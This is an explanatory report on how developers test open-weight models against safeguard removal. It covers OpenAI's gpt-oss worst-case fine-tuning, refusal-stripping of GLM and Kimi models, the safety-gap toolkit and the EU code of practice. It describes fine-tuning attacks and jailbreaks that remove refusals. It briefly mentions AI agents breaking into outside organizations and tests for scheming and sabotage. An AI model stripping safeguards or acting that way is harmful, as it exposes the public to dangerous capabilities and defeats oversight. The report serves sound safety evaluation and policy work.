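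That result concerns the model's refusals. Bypassing them can't add to the model's skill, so the result neither supports nor contradicts Moonshot's claim about exploit writing. It makes the data removal more important, because any reduction in skill still limits an attacker who has got past the refusals.

Agent Arena, a public ranking based on more than 17,500 real work sessions, placed K3.1 Pro first among open-weight models and 13th overall. This is outside evidence about the model's general ability, not about the filter.

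Anyone with enough hardware can now measure how well the released model writes exploits, using public benchmarks in place of Moonshot's. They can't repeat the comparison between the filtered and unfiltered builds, because only Moonshot has the unfiltered one, and publishing it would defeat the purpose of the filter. The company could let a government institute test both builds privately. The UK and US institutes that assessed K3 already have their own exploit tests, and they could fine-tune both builds on the same security material to see how quickly the gap in their exploit-writing ability closes.

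## gpt-oss and Inkling: developers who assumed the safeguards would be removed

Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro without reporting how easily someone could train the missing skill back in. OpenAI assumed that someone would train away the refusals of gpt-oss, which it released in August 2025. Before the release, it therefore trained them away itself and also tried to make the model as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It then decided whether to release gpt-oss based partly on how dangerous the resulting model was.

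According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company used the term "model card" instead of "system card" because other people will build the systems around the models. Some of them will have to add protections that OpenAI's own products already have.

### How OpenAI built its worst case

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments, which used the larger of the two models, with about 117 billion parameters. One altered version complied with nearly all unsafe requests and kept its scores on general benchmarks. OpenAI trained a second version on biology problems and a third on hacking exercises, using the same reinforcement learning system it used for its own reasoning models. It published only a general description of the training and kept the altered weights private.

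The researchers assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure, relevant data and a computing budget of perhaps millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. Most modification tests assume an attacker with far fewer resources. Anthropic spent about $4,400 altering GLM-5.3, at $2 per GPU hour. At that price, the 2.1 million GPU hours that OpenAI used to train gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, so the assumed budget is comparable to the cost of training the model.

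The experiments started from a near-final version of gpt-oss, so the scores don't strictly apply to the weights that people download. Wallace and colleagues say the two versions have similar capabilities, which is plausible.

OpenAI compared the altered models with o3, a closed model, and with three open-weight models that were already public: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which its safety framework calls for stronger safeguards. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

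### What the altered models could do

The table shows how the biology version did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss against experts | Altered gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | 20% | Above | No clear difference |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on knowledge | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | About level with Kimi K2 |
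| ProtocolQA: errors in published lab procedures | 42% (median) | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench: errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below | Clearly above |

Wallace and colleagues report that the altered model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and trailed it on the other three. The model card ranks o3 first on all of these tests except the written answers, for which it gives no ranking. On four further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and scored 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser.

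Testing only the released model would have been misleading. On the questions that required written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the altered model outscored the experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a browser.

The hacking version improved much less. It scored 3 points below o3 on professional-level "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string. Its small gain over the original gpt-oss could be due to chance. None of the models completed any of the five simulated network attacks without help.

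The original gpt-oss never refused these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. It failed mostly because it managed time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but they would be hard to hide against a live system.

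OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered models didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity. The company also found that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities of open models but wouldn't substantially advance them. Both findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

### Half as much biology data

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data. It reused GPT-4o's filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards, and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut made a difference, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model that performs similarly on general benchmarks but whose training data had not been cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they did about equally well on biology.

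The researchers conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety. They also suggest, more encouragingly, that an attacker might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. Neither conclusion is very secure, because o4-mini wasn't built to match gpt-oss and may differ from it in many other ways.

Halving a dataset is also much weaker than removing a subject from it. If 200 documents contain a fact, about 100 remain, which may be enough for a model to learn it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues removed every flagged document, so the result for gpt-oss doesn't contradict theirs. Wallace and colleagues list restoring the filtered documents as a possible source of further gains, but they didn't test whether it would make gpt-oss more dangerous.

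### The outside review

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of those as adopted, while METR's table lists eight.

The review changed the tests. METR asked OpenAI to report which failures came from refusals and which from lack of ability, and OpenAI added results for a version of the model trained only to stop refusing. OpenAI also added a new benchmark, TroubleshootingBench, and training data on faulty lab procedures.

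But METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The draft it reviewed had preliminary results for an altered o4-mini, because the main experiments on gpt-oss came later. METR's nondisclosure agreement also gave OpenAI approval over its published account. METR reports that OpenAI asked for one material cut, a reference to a confidential draft, and that METR's conclusions stayed the same.

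METR's main remaining concern was the definition of High. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but didn't share them, even after METR raised this again. Outsiders can therefore see that the altered model scored below o3 but can't check how far either model was from OpenAI's limit.

ProtocolQA may have mattered a great deal, because METR notes that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on the other three biology tests. OpenAI's version has 108 questions, so a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 5 points. One reviewer wanted OpenAI to drop the test from its criteria because it covers real lab problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it measured something the other tests didn't. TroubleshootingBench somewhat supports OpenAI's judgment, because o3 fell short of the experts there too.

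### Estimating the harm that remains

These experiments show that OpenAI could train away gpt-oss's refusals, and they estimate the harm that someone could do afterwards.

With W and a(W) again standing for the weights before and after an attack, let C be a model's score on dangerous tasks. OpenAI made two claims about attacks within its assumed budget:

C(a(W)) < t

C(a(W)) − C(V) is small

The first is about absolute risk, where t is the level OpenAI considers too dangerous. The second is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available, and V is the strongest open-weight model already public.

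Neither claim requires a durable safeguard. A developer could truthfully make both about a weak model that never refuses anything. The approach is therefore useful while no known method reliably protects refusals against fine-tuning. It stops working once the altered model passes t, because the developer then needs either a safeguard that survives modification or a reason to publish a dangerous model anyway. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open-weight models may reach High if progress continues, and that safe releases will then require new methods.

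"Worst case" here means the worst that OpenAI managed to produce. The developer chooses the attack and decides when to stop, and a half-hearted attempt makes its model look safer. The rules for sound modification tests, such as tuning the attack and trying larger budgets, therefore apply here too. OpenAI had unusually good training methods, and none of the several other ways it tried to improve the hacking results added more than four points. Even so, Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training dataset was fairly small and included no previously unknown flaws in real software, and that more elaborate tools might have helped.

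The estimate can also go out of date while the weights remain available. Many of gpt-oss's hacking failures came from a general weakness at long tasks, and developers have since become much better at training models for such work. Z.ai reports that post-training alone more than doubled the exploit-writing score between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Most attackers have far fewer resources than Z.ai, but a method that only a large company can use today may be cheap enough for them in two years.

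An attacker may also benefit from retraining that someone else paid for. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for its own work and publishes the new weights. OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker didn't cover that case, and METR wasn't asked to assess it.

### Comparing a new model with those already public

The argument for judging marginal risk is that withholding a model protects few people if attackers can download an equally capable one. OpenAI's comparison probably overstated gpt-oss's lead over the three open competitors, because the company fine-tuned only its own model for dangerous tasks and mostly ran the others without a browser.

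However, the baseline can rise quickly. SecureBio found the altered gpt-oss generally stronger than DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out partway through OpenAI's assessment, and in follow-up tests OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss. Releasing the model therefore appeared to add less risk than before, even though its capabilities hadn't changed.

Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher on a dangerous task than the best one before it. Every developer can say that its release adds little, yet after ten releases the best public model scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues warn about this pattern themselves and say developers should also consider absolute risk. Papadatos of SaferAI goes further in The Next Web, arguing that the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". Following that rule requires a fixed limit,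 which a comparison with other models can't provide.

Comparing scores also leaves out how easy a model is to use. The larger gpt-oss fits on a single 80-gigabyte GPU, and the smaller one runs on machines with 16 gigabytes of memory, while Kimi K2 needs far more hardware. An attacker with one good GPU could therefore gain a lot from gpt-oss even if Kimi K2 scored the same. Wallace and colleagues note that they didn't measure how easy the models are to run and fine-tune.

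### Inkling

Neither Inkling nor Inkling-Small, the open-weight models Thinking Machines described in July 2026, was among the most capable models available. The company therefore mainly assessed whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether their ability to handle images and audio, their customizability or their accessibility would make harmful capabilities easier to use.

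The assessment consisted of internal tests, outside testing before release, and a fine-tuning study meant to bring out the models' worst-case capabilities. The company concluded from all three that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines published the subjects of its internal tests, which covered knowledge of weapons and hacking, the ability to apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and a broad range of other misuse, including misuse by agents with tools. Another set of tests paired harmful prompts with similar-looking harmless ones, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company reported that both models performed in line with other open-weight models.

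It also named the four outside testers and what each examined:

| Tester | Subject |
|---|---|
| Scale AI | General misuse |
| Handshake AI | Vulnerable users, including self-harm, eating disorders and child safety |
| FAR.AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cybersecurity |
| Apollo Research | Scheming, sabotage and whether the model recognizes that it is being tested |

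This is a wider range of subjects than OpenAI's review covered. But FAR.AI's work is the most relevant to what an attacker could do with the model, so the number of testers is a poor measure of how thoroughly they covered that question.

Matching other open-weight models is also a modest standard. GLM-5.2, one of the best known, refused none of SaferAI's offensive hacking tasks. For riskier models, Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, starting, for example, with monitored access or hosted fine-tuning. On this view, a model too risky to publish today might be safe to publish later if defenders have used the time to prepare. Such preparation seems more realistic for software flaws, which people can patch, than for biological weapons.

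### The safety gap

The rise in OpenAI's score on the written biology questions, from zero to above the experts' score, is an extreme example of a safety gap. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) defines this gap as the difference in effective dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards. FAR.AI published the toolkit, which developers can use to estimate the gap for their own models.

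A direct test would need realistic dangerous questions with expert answers, which would be risky to publish. The toolkit instead combines two measurements:

E = accuracy × compliance

Safety gap = E without safeguards − E with safeguards

Accuracy is the model's score on the WMDP benchmark, measured so that a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that the model fulfills. Dombrowski and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,111 such requests, 283 of them about biological weapons, and had another language model judge the replies.

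The tests covered Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In the Llama family, accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards raised compliance with harmful requests from typically under 5% to as much as 95%. It barely changed accuracy, so Meta's safety training had mostly affected the models' willingness to answer rather than their knowledge.

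The gap therefore grew with model size. At 95% compliance, E would be about 0.52 for the smallest Llama model and 0.81 for the largest. With safeguards in place, E stayed below 0.05 for most sizes, so anyone who tested only the released models would have seen almost no increase in danger. The gap also grew with size in the Qwen models. Fine-tuning usually made answers to harmless trivia questions worse, by 10 to 30 percentage points in Llama, but less so in the larger models.

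Multiplying the two numbers has some odd effects, as these invented examples show.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance, before → after | E, before → after | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the subject and refuses | 80% | 5% → 95% | 0.04 → 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Knows the subject and never refuses | 80% | 95% → 95% | 0.76 → 0.76 | 0 |
| Only guesses, but refuses | 25% | 5% → 95% | 0.01 → 0.24 | 0.23 |

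A large gap means that a model's safety depends on refusals, not that the model is worse than one with a small gap. A model that never refuses has no gap, yet it is the most dangerous to release. This matters for the Llama results too, since the 70-billion-parameter model complied with more requests than the others even before anyone altered it. For a release decision, E without safeguards is more useful than the gap.

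The model that only guesses gets 0.24, because a quarter of its answers are right by chance. If accuracy is rescaled so that guessing counts as zero, the smallest Llama model's 55% becomes 40% and the largest one's 85% becomes 80%. The largest model's score is then twice the smallest's, rather than about one and a half times. The small model's 40% may still be too high, because WMDP's answer options give away some of the answers.

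Dombrowski and colleagues also point out that a model may be worse at answering dangerous questions than at answering the harmless ones in WMDP, in which case E would be too high. They tested only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning.

Those models are now old, but later tests have found similarly large changes in compliance. When Anthropic altered GLM-5.3, most of its refusals disappeared while its science scores held up. FAR.AI got Kimi K3.1 Pro to comply with almost every harmful request without changing the weights, so that model's safety gap could matter even to someone who never fine-tunes it.

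## The EU code of practice: what developers are asked to show

OpenAI decided for itself which evidence about gpt-oss to publish. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models, including open-weight ones, now have a legal duty to test them and reduce their risks. A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to meet that duty.

### Open weights under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to document them for regulators and for companies that build on them. Developers must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The Act exempts open-source models from the documentation duties (the official text is on the European Commission's *Article 53* page) if the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage, under a licence that lets anyone use, modify and distribute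 the model.

The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The European Commission's *Recital 104* page explains that an open-source licence alone doesn't excuse such a model from the Act's obligations. Publishing a model's weights makes the model more transparent, so regulators have less need for separate documents, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that developers of these models must notify the Commission and take steps to ensure safety and security, even if the model is open-source.

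The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though the Commission can also designate smaller models. gpt-oss-120b may fall below that threshold. OpenAI trained it for 2.1 million GPU hours. At about 10¹⁵ operations per second per GPU, roughly the top 16-bit speed of the processors it used, that comes to 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations. So the Act may not have required the tests that OpenAI ran on the model.

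### Enforcement by late 2026

The duties took effect on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. For models already on the market when the duties began, such as the original DeepSeek-R1, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

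The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Stan (2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*) puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The Commission's AI Office sent its first information requests on August 24, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies received one, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), but the Commission hasn't published the full list. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about incidents in which their AI agents broke into outside organizations. The two companies had already volunteered documents, but the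 AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission has faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying in September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. A recall order wouldn't reach the copies of an open-weight model that people already have, so evidence gathered before release matters more for open-weight models than for closed ones.

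### Who signed the code

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories in September 2026, plus xAI, which signed only the safety chapter. Several of them, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Mistral AI, publish open-weight models. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai were not on the list. Meta had announced that it wouldn't sign, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025).

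Developers that don't sign the code still have to comply with the Act. Under Article 55, if the developer of a systemic-risk model follows neither an approved code nor a European standard, it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. Signing makes compliance easier to demonstrate, but the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* reproduces a statement that following the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

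### Safeguards under fine-tuning

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. Under Measure 5.1, safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", and developers must take their release strategy into account.

The measure's examples of safeguards include filtering training data, training a model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and holding back the weights at first. The list doesn't separate safeguards in the weights from those in the application layer. But a developer that takes its release strategy into account can't reasonably count a filter on its own servers as protection for downloaded copies. Appendix 1.3.3 supports this reading by listing release strategy and vulnerability to the removal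 of guardrails among possible sources of risk.

The code sets no budget for modifying a model, so "sufficiently robust" has no fixed meaning. It is much more specific about attackers who try to steal unpublished weights. Developers must protect against groups comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A fine-tuning test with the same €1 million budget would be very demanding, since Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 cost about $4,400.

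The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning is in Appendix 3.2. Developers must try to bring out a model's full capabilities at least as well as the attackers in their risk scenarios could, and fine-tuning is one of the suggested methods. Because developers write the scenarios, they have a lot of control over how much effort the testing takes. A developer that expects only amateur attackers can justify a much weaker test than one that expects a professional team.

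Developers must also test their safeguards under attack, and Appendix 3.3 requires deeper testing the more the release decision depends on those safeguards. OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss depended very little on refusals, because the company assumed that attackers would remove them. A developer whose model is too dangerous without refusals would need strong evidence that they last. Such evidence may be impossible to get at present, since Casper and colleagues report that the best tamper resistance confirmed by independent testers lasts only several hundred fine-tuning steps. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the developer to reduce it before going ahead, and if necessary to keep the weights private.

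Each developer also decides what counts as an unacceptable risk. Measure 4.1 calls for measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and a safety margin that allows for safeguards being bypassed or switched off. The AI Office sees these levels in full, which METR did not when it reviewed gpt-oss.

### Evaluation without safeguards and by outsiders

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators must have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as one trained only to be helpful, if one exists. They also need enough engineering support to notice when refusals have artificially lowered a capability score. Measure 7.3 requires the developer to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out the model's full capabilities. This comparison is close to the safety gap that Dombrowski and colleagues measure.

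It is less clear whether "fewest safeguards" covers a build like Moonshot's K3.1 Pro without the data removal. The code lists data filtering as an example of a safeguard, so an unfiltered build could qualify if the developer already has one, but no measure requires a developer to train one for comparison.

Appendix 3.5 also requires independent outside evaluation, with two exceptions. One is for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call that stays open for 20 business days. The other is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an accepted reference model. Such a model must not score meaningfully higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks or have other known differences that would materially increase the risk. An open-weight model probably wouldn't qualify just by matching a closed model's scores, because anyone can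 remove the open-weight model's safeguards.

Under Measure 3.5, developers should give a suitable number of outside evaluators free access to the model after release, again including the version with the fewest safeguards. Publishing the weights gives evaluators the released model but not an unpublished version trained only to be helpful. The developer normally can't delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days.

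### Applying the code to "we fixed the model"

The table shows what evidence a signatory would have to give the AI Office if it announced that a new version of its open-weight model was safer, and what it could decide for itself. The required evidence would go in the Model Report, the safety file the code requires for each model.

| Question about the fix | Required evidence | Left to the developer |
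|---|---|---|
| Is it in the weights? | A description of each version and its safeguards (Measures 7.1 and 7.3) | Whether to test the old and new bare weights on the same requests |
| Does it survive fine-tuning? | Tests of safeguards under attack, as far as the release decision depends on them (Appendix 3.3) | The kinds of modification, the budget and the pass mark |
| How dangerous is the model without it? | Risk with safeguards and with capabilities fully brought out (Measure 7.3) | Which attackers to plan for |
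| Did it cause the improvement? | All relevant test results, compared across versions (Measure 7.3) | Whether to train a matched build |
| Has anyone else checked? | Outside evaluation, unless an exception applies (Appendix 3.5) | Which qualified evaluator to use |

In the invented example from the first section, harmful compliance fell from 12% to 3% on the developer's service but only from 60% to 57% on bare weights. The developer could truthfully report the service figures and describe its improved filter as a safeguard. But it would also have to explain how its safeguards meet Measure 5.1, and the filter can't meet it for a model people download. The code doesn't specifically require these four measurements, so an official would have to notice the problem and ask for the bare-weights figures.

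Measure 7.1 covers model versions in use as well as those the developer currently offers, and the code's definition of "use" includes use by other people. A developer that has replaced a model therefore still has to describe the old weights while people are running them.

A fix doesn't always require a new report straight away. Measure 7.6 requires an update when a developer has reason to think its case for the model's safety has been seriously weakened, and a fix normally strengthens that case. But the problem that prompted the fix could trigger an update, especially if it was a serious incident. Otherwise, the fix might first appear in the update that developers must generally make every six months for their most capable models.

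The public may see very little of this evidence. Under Measure 10.2, developers publish only a summary of the report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove commercially sensitive details. Someone deciding whether to download the new version might learn that the developer tested its safeguards against fine-tuning, but not the test's budget or result.

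### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's new AI safety law rely heavily on developers' disclosures. Huxiu reports that SB 53 counts the computing used to retrain a model toward the threshold at which the law applies to a developer, and that the Illinois law also covers the development stage. The main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model. Risk assessments of internal use and annual outside audits provide some indirect control over training.

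None of these provisions specifically requires a test of modified weights. Counting the computing used for retraining helps determine which developers the law covers, but doesn't measure how retraining affects a model's safeguards. An annual audit could include such a test if the developer had promised one in its own safety framework. Any of the three laws could still require testing elsewhere in its full text.

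### What developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of open-weight language models released in 2025, one from each of ten organizations. Six organizations mentioned curating training data for safety, in passages ranging from a few sentences to a full section. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering or releasing it in stages. Only OpenAI reported how its model, gpt-oss, behaved after deliberate fine-tuning.

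The survey covered only what developers wrote, and it didn't judge the quality of their methods. It is also slightly out of date, because it used download figures from October 2025. Thinking Machines has since reported a fine-tuning study for Inkling.

Four of the ten organizations (Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI) have signed the EU code. All four mentioned data curation, compared with two of the other six. This doesn't show that the code improved reporting, since ten models are a small sample and some of the documents are older than the code.

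Developers also differ in how they apply their own safety rules. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) note in *Beyond the Binary* that Meta published its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. They argue that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

### The missing measurements

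A common standard would need better tests than today's. Casper and colleagues say that no existing framework covers all the ways to modify a model, which makes results hard to compare. Most studies of tamper resistance focus on fine-tuning. Researchers have not yet properly tested hardened models against pruning (deleting parts of the network), merging with another model, or compression.

No one knows which attacks a sound evaluation must include and which are redundant. Testing every combination of data, learning rate and training length is impractical, so evaluators need evidence about which ones they can leave out. It is also unclear whether attackers would struggle to find suitable training data.

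An important test of data filtering would compare a large model that never learned a dangerous subject with one that did, letting both search the web. Human experts find better answers online than beginners do, so the filtered model might also make poorer use of a search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

Proof of training is a cryptographic method that would let a developer prove it had left certain data out or applied a particular safety procedure. Outsiders could then check a claim like Moonshot's without seeing the training data. But generating such a proof for a model with billions of parameters currently takes far too much computing power, and many safety procedures are hard to express in a form that a proof can cover.

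Casper and colleagues want developers to publish their methods and evaluations as well as their weights, and to agree on norms for reporting them. They acknowledge that companies have little incentive to do this. Some major developers discourage outside testing through their legal terms or technical restrictions, and don't consistently promise legal protection to researchers who test their safeguards in good faith.
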